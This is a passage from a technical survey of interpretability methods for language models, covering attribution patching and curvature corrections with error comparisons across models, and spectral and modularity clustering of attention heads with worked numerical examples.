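### Integrated gradients

All of these estimates assume that the metric's slope stays constant as the patch changes the head's output. Suppose a head's output is a single number $a$, the metric is $M(a) = 4a - a^2$, and the patch changes $a$ from 0 to 3. The slope at 0 is 4, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 4 × 3 = 12. The true effect is $M(3) - M(0) = 3$. The estimate is too high because the slope falls from 4 to −2 as $a$ goes from 0 to 3.

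Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \delta\cdot\nabla M(h+t\delta)\,dt \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \delta\cdot\nabla M\!\left(h+t_k\delta\right) .$$

In the example, the average slope is 1, which gives the right answer, 1 × 3 = 3. The integral is exact for any smooth metric, and the sum approaches it as the number of steps $S$ grows.

Integrated gradients applied one head at a time takes more compute than exact activation patching, the measurement it approximates. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, and each head needs its own path because the other heads have to stay at their clean values. With ten steps and 1,024 heads, that is 10,240 of each per prompt, while exact activation patching needs only 1,024 forward passes. The per-head method therefore makes sense only as a benchmark for other estimates.

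Researchers can reduce the cost by moving many heads along the path together, so that $S$ steps cover all of them. The scores then mix each head's own effect with its interactions with the others. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scales all the attention weights $A$ in a layer up from zero together:

$$\text{Attr}_h = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. As a guide to which heads to delete, this score clearly beat the measured effect of deleting each head alone. It was only about as good as the one-step gradient score, which is much cheaper.

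### Flat softmaxes and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching gives an important component a score near zero.

One is a saturated softmax. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes to the query or key hardly affect it, so the gradient almost vanishes even if the patch would redirect the head completely. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score going into the softmax is 6 higher than the second's. The first token receives 99.8% of the attention, and the slope of that share with respect to its score is only 0.0025. If the patch lowers the score by 8, the share falls to 12%, but the straight-line estimate is a fall of 2 percentage points. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$,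 which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} .$$

For all queries and keys together, this takes less extra compute than two forward passes. It doesn't help with softmaxes further downstream, which probably matter more in some tasks than in others. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching a whole internal state kept 90% of its effect with the attention weights frozen, so most of that effect didn't depend on changes in the attention weights.

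The gradient estimate can also fail when a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The proposed fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. An estimate that is tiny only because two paths cancel will become large when one of them is blocked. GradDrop helps less when the researcher averages over many prompts, because an exact cancellation on one prompt rarely recurs on the next.

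Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP\*. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. The ranking can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-scoring ones to put a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the error itself. By Taylor's theorem,

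$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \tfrac{1}{6}L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3 ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the head's output. The constant $L_3$ limits how fast the curvature itself changes along the path. In the example, $H = -2$, so the second-order term is ½ × (−2) × 3² = −9. Adding it to the estimate of 12 gives the true effect, 3. The correction is perfect here because a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

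Their reliability score compares the correction with the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|} .$$

In the example, the score is 18/24 = 0.75. A score near 0 means the straight line is a good approximation, and a score near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or change its sign. The score divides by the estimate because the true effect is unknown until someone patches the head. It can therefore understate the error. In the example, a score of 0.75 corresponds to an error of 9, which is three times the true effect.

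Computing $H$ in full would take far too much compute, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates $\delta\cdot\nabla M$ to give $H\delta$. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

When the patch is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the path into $K$ equal parts and applies the correction to each:

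$$\hat\Delta_{K} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(h_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(h_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad h_{k-1} = h + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta .$$

The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$, so five steps reduce it by a factor of 25.

Zhang and Wang tried correcting the gradient estimate for MLP neurons with the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, which takes very little compute. This produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two hardly correlated ($r = 0.04$). Most of the full network's curvature comes from the response of later layers. Zhang and Wang conclude that fixes such as AtP\* are structurally incomplete. That seems right, but AtP\* still lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% in their comparison on the heads of Pythia-410M.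 The HVP correction lowered it to 1.0%.

### How well the correction works

The main test compared each method with exact activation patching on the five components with the largest true effects. The tasks were IOI, fact completion, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. The figures are average errors as a percentage of the range of true effects.

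| Task and model | Attribution patching | HVP, 1 step | HVP, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
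| Greater-than, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The five-step correction helped everywhere, and on IOI it removed most of the error in four of the five models. The exception was Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that a single step more than doubled the error. On facts, even the best method left errors of 32% to 64%.

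The remaining errors are puzzling because integrated gradients should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps increases. For Pythia-410M on IOI, the error rose from 17.3% to 18.5% when the number of steps increased from 10 to 35. Coarse steps therefore can't fully explain the error, and some of it probably comes from a difference between what the estimates and the exact patches measure.

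Better estimates changed the ranking of heads mainly near the top. On IOI in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect (0.765), but attribution patching scored it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The HVP correction raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was a clear warning that the attribution patching estimate might be wrong. Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but in the original circuit it is a previous-token head. The correction also raised the overlap with the true top ten from 80% to 90%, but the rank correlation over all 144 heads hardly changed, from 0.568 to 0.567.

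Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a procedure they call Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Fix only the flagged ones with the HVP correction.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. The score is sensitive to large errors but not specific to them. At a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

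The saving in compute is doubtful, however, because the reliability score contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which is twice the correction. Anyone who has computed the score for a head can correct that head with almost no extra compute. Flagging saves compute only if the third step uses a method that needs more of it, such as the multi-step version or exact patching.

There is a related problem with computing the correction for all heads at once, as Zhang and Wang describe. If $\delta$ contains the changes to every head, the part of the result that belongs to head $i$ is

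$$\delta_i\cdot(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

The first term is the curvature that matters for patching head $i$ alone, and the sum is its interactions with all the other heads. Excluding the interactions exactly requires a separate calculation for each head, so the researcher might as well patch the heads directly, with one forward pass each. The correction isn't much needed for a few hundred or a thousand heads. It is more useful for tens of thousands of components or more, if the interactions turn out to be small.

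### Using a few exact measurements

Another option is to patch some components exactly and use the errors found to correct the other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes one such method, Guided-AP. On a single prompt, many components have errors of the same sign, so Guided-AP patches a small representative sample and adds the median error to the estimate for every component left unpatched. It uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

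For the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest components instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on IOI.

For attention heads they used a different version, which assumes that each head's error is similar across prompts of one task. They measured some heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts and added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in both models they tested. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, which are not typical prompts.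 They project that the method needs 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves computation, more than many studies of heads use.

### Attribution patching in a 70-billion-parameter model

How much the errors matter depends on what the ranking is for. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution patching with full activation patching on all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. After three solved examples, the model saw seven words in an abstract pattern such as AAABAAA and had to supply the eighth, here B. The corrupted prompts scrambled the pattern, and each patch replaced a head's output with its average over clean prompts.

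The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of .983 but a Spearman correlation of only .60. Pearson's measure depends mostly on the few heads with large effects, on which the methods agreed. Spearman's uses only the ranks, so it gives equal weight to the thousands of heads whose effects are close to zero and whose order is easily disturbed. The top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, the top 50 by 90% and the top 150 by 91%. So attribution patching was a good way to find the most influential heads in this model, but not to rank the many heads with little effect.

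Pinier and colleagues then used attribution patching in 16 more models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, to ask whether heads that *represent* the pattern are also the ones that produce the answer. They compared the causal ranking with two rankings based on representational geometry, meaning which inputs produce similar outputs from a head and which produce different ones:

- The concept score is high if a head's outputs are similar for items with the same abstract pattern, whether the items use English words, German words or symbols.
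- The brain score is high if the similarities between a head's outputs for the different patterns match those in the EEG recordings of people doing the same task.

They zero-ablated heads cumulatively from the top of each ranking and subtracted the damage done by removing equally many random heads. These are the largest average losses over the 17 models:

| Ranking | Accuracy lost beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
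|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the largest causal effects (2.4% of the total) reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Brain scores had almost no correlation with causal scores in any model (.017 on average). Still, over the first 30% of heads removed, choosing heads by geometry did more damage than choosing them at random in all 17 models for the concept ranking and in 15 for the brain ranking.

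Attention patterns were an even less reliable guide. Many of the heads with high brain scores attended to the odd one out in the sequence, such as the lone B in AAABAAA, which is also where people tended to look. When Pinier and colleagues ranked all heads by their resemblance to this profile and removed the top 30%, the models scored about 14 points higher than after random removal. A second group attended to the repeated elements, and removing heads of that type lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than random removal. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 130 of them lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. A classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later heads, so the information was still present but the model was less able to use it.

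The random sets in the sweep matched the number of heads removed but not their layers, so part of the gap between the rankings may come from differences in the layers of the heads they select. Zero ablation may also exaggerate the damage. Removing the 800 heads with the largest causal effects reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B to zero, well below chance, which suggests that the removal impaired more than the model's ability to follow the pattern.

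## How spectral clustering forms groups

Saliency scores rate each head separately, so they don't show which heads belong together. Clustering divides the heads into groups whose members are strongly linked or act alike. Spectral clustering does this with the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) traces the idea to 1973, when Donath and Hoffman proposed dividing graphs using eigenvectors and Fiedler connected two-way splits with the Laplacian's second eigenvector.

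### The algorithm

1. Choose the nodes of the graph. These can be all the heads in a model or only the ones with high saliency scores.
2. Build an affinity matrix $W$. The entry $w_{ij}$ measures how strongly heads $i$ and $j$ are linked, either through their weights or through their activity. It must be zero or positive, and $w_{ij}$ must equal $w_{ji}$. If the measure has a direction, because an earlier head feeds a later one, the researcher can add the two directions together.
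3. Form the Laplacian. A head's degree $d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}$ is its total affinity to all the others, and $D$ is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. The plain and normalised Laplacians are
$$L = D - W, \qquad L_{\text{rw}} = D^{-1}L = I - D^{-1}W .$$
4. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where $k$ is the number of groups wanted, and put them side by side as columns.
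5. Run k-means on the rows. Each head now has a row of $k$ numbers, which k-means treats as a point. It assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

The reason this works is easiest to see from an identity. If each head $i$ receives a number $f_i$, then

$$f^{\top}Lf = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2 .$$

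The sum is small when strongly linked heads have similar numbers. It is zero when all the numbers are equal, so the first eigenvalue is always 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector carries no information about groups. The second eigenvector is the best assignment that isn't constant. If the graph consists of $k$ parts with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are 0, and all the heads in one part have identical rows. Adding links between the parts changes the rows only slightly if the links are weak compared with the gap between the $k$th eigenvalue and the next.

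### Four heads in two pairs

Suppose that the affinity is 0.9 between heads 1 and 2 and between heads 3 and 4, and 0.1 between heads from different pairs. Every head has a degree of 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -0.9 & -0.1 & -0.1\\ -0.9 & 1.1 & -0.1 & -0.1\\ -0.1 & -0.1 & 1.1 & -0.9\\ -0.1 & -0.1 & -0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | What it separates |
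|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing |
| 0.4 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | The two pairs |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | Head 1 from head 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, −1) | Head 3 from head 4 |

With $k=2$, heads 1 and 2 both have the row (1, 1), and heads 3 and 4 both have the row (1, −1). K-means then puts one centre on each of these two points.

The eigenvalues can also help estimate the number of groups. The largest jump, or eigengap, comes after the second eigenvalue (from 0.4 to 2), which indicates two groups. The size of the second eigenvalue alone would not be enough, because it would also be 0.4 if all the affinities were 0.1. In that case the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the only gap would come after the first, which indicates a single group.

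### The normalised cut

Spectral clustering is an approximate way to minimise a quantity called the normalised cut. For two groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)} ,$$

where the cut is the total affinity between the groups and the volume of a group is the sum of its heads' degrees. Minimising the cut alone often just splits off one weakly connected node. Dividing by the volumes makes such lopsided splits expensive.

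In the example, four links of 0.1 cross between the pairs and each pair has a volume of 2.2, so the normalised cut is 0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.2 = 0.36. (Some versions of the formula halve this.) Splitting off a single head gives 1.33, and grouping head 1 with head 3 gives 1.82. The normalised cut is also the sum of two probabilities. If a walker moves from head to head, choosing each next head in proportion to its affinity with the current one, it leaves its current pair on 18% of steps. Adding this probability for the two pairs gives 0.36.

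Four heads have only seven two-way splits, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $10^{43}$. Finding the best one is NP-hard. The spectral method makes the problem easier by relaxing it. A split corresponds to a vector $f$ with one value for all the heads in $A$ and another for all those in $B$, and for suitable values

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{f^{\top}Lf}{f^{\top}Df} .$$

If $f$ may instead take any real values and the constant solution is excluded, the second eigenvector of $L_{\text{rw}}$ gives the minimum. Removing a restriction can only lower a minimum, so the second eigenvalue of $L_{\text{rw}}$ is a lower bound on the normalised cut. In the example, that eigenvalue is 0.4/1.1 = 0.36, which equals the cut, so no split is better. *Graph Signal Processing* (2019) works through an eight-node graph in which the signs of one eigenvector give the same split as checking all 127 possible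 splits.

The approximation can also be bad. Von Luxburg describes a family of "cockroach graphs", shaped like ladders with some rungs missing. The best balanced split cuts only two edges, but clustering with the plain Laplacian cuts lengthwise through all the remaining rungs, so the number of edges it cuts grows without limit as the ladder gets longer.

*Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that the plain and normalised Laplacians give much the same groups when all nodes have similar degrees. When degrees vary widely, von Luxburg recommends $L_{\text{rw}}$. The plain Laplacian can produce groups of one node if clustering uses eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to or above the smallest degree. According to *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008), normalised clustering converges to a stable answer as the sample of data points grows. This matters less for attention heads, since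 a model has a fixed set of them.

### Choices that change the groups

The choice of affinity measure probably affects the groups most. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared eight measures of similarity between hidden units in small, fully connected networks. "Upstream" measures compared how two units respond to inputs, and "downstream" measures compared how they affect the output. Measures of the same type produced similar groups, but the upstream groups had very little in common with the downstream ones. The same may well be true of attention heads, because two heads can be active on the same prompts but push the model towards different answers.

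Affinities can't be negative, so a method has to choose how to convert negative correlations. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets them to zero. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) takes absolute values instead, so two heads that are reliably active at opposite times count as closely related. For example, suppose the four heads have correlations of 0.9 within pairs and −0.9 across them. Setting the negative values to zero leaves two completely separate pairs, whereas taking absolute values makes every affinity 0.9, so there are no groups.

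Researchers often delete weak links by setting a threshold or keeping only each node's nearest neighbours. Von Luxburg suggests nearest neighbours as a first choice but warns that the result can be quite sensitive to these choices, and that the rules of thumb for making them have no firm theoretical basis. Thresholding can also make groups look cleaner than they are. In the four-head example, a threshold of 0.2 would delete all the links between the pairs and reduce the normalised cut from 0.36 to 0.

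It can also leave some nodes isolated. A node without links has a degree of zero, so $D^{-1}$ doesn't exist. Small detached clumps become separate groups whether or not they are interesting. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied spectral clustering to the neurons of image classifiers and left out neurons with no remaining connections. Some of their networks still had a normalised cut near zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons had become detached. They retrained those networks because the low value gave little information about the other neurons.

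The researcher also chooses the number of groups. The eigengap is a good guide when the groups are well separated, but when they overlap, the eigenvalues tend to rise smoothly with no clear gap. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups throughout. They got similar results with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but not with 2.

### Measuring a grouping

The silhouette measures how well separated the groups are, without any outside labels. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

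$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

The silhouette value is close to 1 for a head well inside its group and negative for a head closer to another group. If distance is 1 minus affinity, every head in the example has $a=0.1$, $b=0.9$ and $s=0.89$. Researchers can calculate the average silhouette for several values of $k$ and choose the $k$ with the highest average.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings of the same heads, such as the results of two runs, or a clustering and a set of known roles. It counts the pairs of heads that are together in both groupings ($S$), in the first ($S_1$) and in the second ($S_2$), and corrects for chance:

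$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(S_1+S_2)-E}, \qquad E = \frac{S_1S_2}{\text{number of pairs}} .$$

Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C;Y)}{H(C)+H(Y)} ,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between groupings $C$ and $Y$, and $H$ is the entropy of each. It runs from 0 to 1 but has no correction for chance. Compare the grouping {1,2}, {3,4} with {1,2,3}, {4}. One pair of heads is together in both, which is exactly the number expected by chance ($E = 2\times3/6 = 1$), so the ARI is 0. The NMI is 0.34.

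Neither index is independent evidence if the researcher used it to choose the clustering. Xu ran spectral clustering with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 groups and kept the version with the highest ARI against labels based on what each head attends to. Some of the agreement with those labels therefore comes from the selection.

### K-means and Louvain

K-means can also run on the original data, without a Laplacian. It then needs a vector for each head, such as the head's activity on a thousand prompts, and it tends to find compact groups around a centre. Spectral clustering needs only pairwise affinities, so it also works with connection strengths, which don't come with coordinates. It can find elongated groups too, in which each member is close to a few others but the two ends are far apart.

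Many studies of heads use neither method. They look for communities by maximising modularity, which compares the affinity within groups with what the heads' degrees alone would predict:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{d_id_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j), \qquad 2m = \sum_i d_i .$$

Here $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if heads $i$ and $j$ are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The resolution $\gamma$ is usually 1, and higher values favour smaller communities. Without the second term, putting all the heads in one community would always maximise $Q$. In the four-head example, 82% of the affinity lies within the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from the heads' degrees, so $Q = 0.32$. Putting all four heads in one community gives 0, and putting each in its own community gives −0.25.

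The usual way to maximise $Q$ is the Louvain method. In *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) tested it on a Belgian phone network with 2.6 million customers. Every node starts as its own community. The algorithm moves nodes one at a time into whichever neighbouring community raises $Q$ most, then merges each community into a single node. It repeats both steps until no move raises $Q$. Unlike spectral clustering, it doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

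But the number still depends on $\gamma$. Li and colleagues tried 16 values between 0.5 and 2 and kept the partition with the highest $Q(\gamma)$. This rule is flawed because raising $\gamma$ lowers the score of any fixed partition. For instance, the example's partition into two pairs scores 0.57 at $\gamma=0.5$ and −0.18 at $\gamma=2$. Applied as written, the rule will nearly always choose the lowest $\gamma$ and so tend towards a few large communities. Scoring every partition at $\gamma=1$ would avoid the problem.

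Louvain's result can also change with the order in which it visits the nodes. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applied it to a graph of GPT-2 small's heads and found five communities, which were stable across ten random seeds. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) handles any variation by running Louvain 100 times, counting how often each pair of nodes lands in the same community, and clustering those counts.

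### Other meanings of "spectral"

The spectrum of a matrix is its set of eigenvalues or, more loosely, singular values, so some papers with "spectral" in their titles don't involve clustering heads. Some analyse the singular values of a single head's weights or outputs. For example, the effective rank in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives each head a score but doesn't assign heads to groups.

Another line of work does use a Laplacian, but the nodes of its graph are tokens and the links are attention weights. Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, averages the attention of all the heads in a layer into one graph. Properties of the graph, such as its second-smallest eigenvalue (the Fiedler value), help distinguish valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones, with 83% to 86% accuracy in cross-validation. Averaging removes the differences between heads, so the method can't group them. *Spectral Archaeology*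 (2026) builds the same kind of graph and treats a low Fiedler value as a sign that the tokens fall into isolated clusters.

Two cases are easier to confuse with spectral clustering of heads. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) runs spectral clustering on an attention matrix, but it groups data points in the prompt. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) sorts the heads of image models into categories, but it describes each head by the spectrum of that head's own attention graph, whose nodes are image patches rather than heads.

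### Groups from noise

K-means returns $k$ groups for any data, and Louvain can find a partition with positive modularity even in a random network. The null term in the modularity formula doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm searches a huge number of partitions for the one whose within-group connections most exceed that term. To test whether a grouping reflects real structure, researchers need to run the same analysis on a null model, which is data with the structure of interest destroyed and everything else kept as similar as possible.

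| What the researchers shuffle | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The weights in each layer (Filan and colleagues) | The set of weight values in the layer | Whether the arrangement of the weights creates the groups |
| The timing of each head's activity (Li and colleagues) | How each head's activity fluctuates on its own | Whether heads are active together |
| The links in the graph (Li and colleagues) | The number of links per head | Whether there is more community structure than the degrees imply |
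| The role labels of known heads (Li and colleagues) | The communities | Whether the communities match the roles |

The choice of null model can reverse a conclusion about clusterability. Filan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. These networks had a lower normalised cut than untrained networks, which indicates that they were more clusterable. But they were not reliably more clusterable than copies of themselves with shuffled weights, so the distribution of the weights was enough to explain the low value. Several large image classifiers, however, were more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

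A null model also shows what score to expect by chance, which is often not zero. Li and colleagues compared their communities in GPT-2 small with the seven roles in the IOI circuit. Shuffling the role labels still gave an average NMI of about 0.17, so an NMI of 0.2 would have been barely above chance.

Even the ARI, which corrects for chance, can have a baseline above zero if the researcher reports the best of several results. Xu studied OLMoE, a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Xu divided 2,000 prompts into four sets according to this routing, clustered the heads separately for each set, and took the highest ARI, 0.191. With random sets of prompts, the same procedure gave an average of 0.085. None of the ten random divisions reached 0.191, but the smallest p-value possible with ten divisions is 1/11, or about 0.09.

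## Grouping components by their weights

A researcher can build an affinity matrix from a model's trained weights without running any prompts, so the resulting groups of components don't depend on the choice of prompts or behaviour metric. Researchers first tried this on the neurons of small image classifiers and only recently extended it to the attention heads of language models.

### Clusters of neurons in image classifiers

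*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of work by Filan and colleagues, treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. The networks were plain feed-forward classifiers of small images, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers trained half of them with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They pruned 90% of each network's weights, ran spectral clustering with four groups, and compared the network's normalised cut with those of 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

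| Training images | Dropout | Normalised cut, trained | Normalised cut, shuffled | Networks with a lower cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
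| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

The differences were consistent but small. Even in the most clusterable networks, on average 43% of a group's link strength led out of the group (the cut divided by four), compared with 50% in their shuffled copies, so the groups were far from separate modules. CIFAR-10 without dropout was a clear exception, since five of those ten networks were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

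The researchers also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and ended up no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised the labels, and each of the ten was more clusterable than all its shuffles. Clusters therefore seem to develop when a network learns. But random labels have no meaningful subtasks that groups of neurons could specialise in, so clusters in the weights aren't evidence of a meaningful division of labour.

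The structure of the task can still affect how clusterable a network is. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, the network had to add two unrelated digits and give the last digit of the sum, so it could process the halves separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. Compared with their own shuffles, the networks that added digits were more clusterable. The results were less consistent for larger VGG networks. Those trained on CIFAR-10 were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles only with both dropout and pruning.

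A network trained on a task with independent parts may not develop a separate group of neurons for each part. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. They clustered the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights. Ordinary training and training with noise of constant size both mixed the four inputs together. Four clear clusters appeared only when the noise added to each neuron grew with that neuron's activity.

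Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. They split each cluster by layer, removed the neurons of one piece at a time and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Unusually many clusters were among the most damaging sets to remove, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random set. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means no difference from random sets, the average was 1.21 for a VGG trained on ImageNet and 0.68 for VGGs trained on CIFAR-10.

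The clusters' functions were also hard to name. Hod and colleagues could usually construct an image that activated a whole cluster more strongly than a comparable image activated a random set of neurons, which suggests that a cluster's neurons respond to related features. However, removing a cluster rarely harmed performance on some classes of image much more than on others. In these tests, clusters based on correlated activity did about as well as those based on weights.

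### How far one head reads what another writes

The weight between two connected neurons can serve as the link between them, but two attention heads have no such weight because they communicate only through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore defined the composition score, which multiplies the matrix describing what an earlier head writes by the one describing what a later head reads. If the earlier head writes in directions that the later head doesn't read, the product is close to zero.

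In the notation used so far, with $W$ for the writer's OV matrix and $R$ for the reader's matrix, the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert W R\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F\,\lVert R\rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. A later head can read an earlier one in three ways, each with its own $R$:

- **Q-composition** uses $R = W_{QK}$. The writer affects the reader's queries, and so what the reader looks for.
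- **K-composition** uses $R = W_{QK}^{\top}$. The writer affects the keys, and so which positions match. A previous-token head feeds an induction head in this way.
- **V-composition** uses the reader's own OV matrix. The writer affects the content that the reader passes on.

Wang generalises the score to any component that writes to or reads from the stream, including MLP neurons and the embedding matrices, and calls it the coupling coefficient. Its square is a weighted average:

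$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell} .$$

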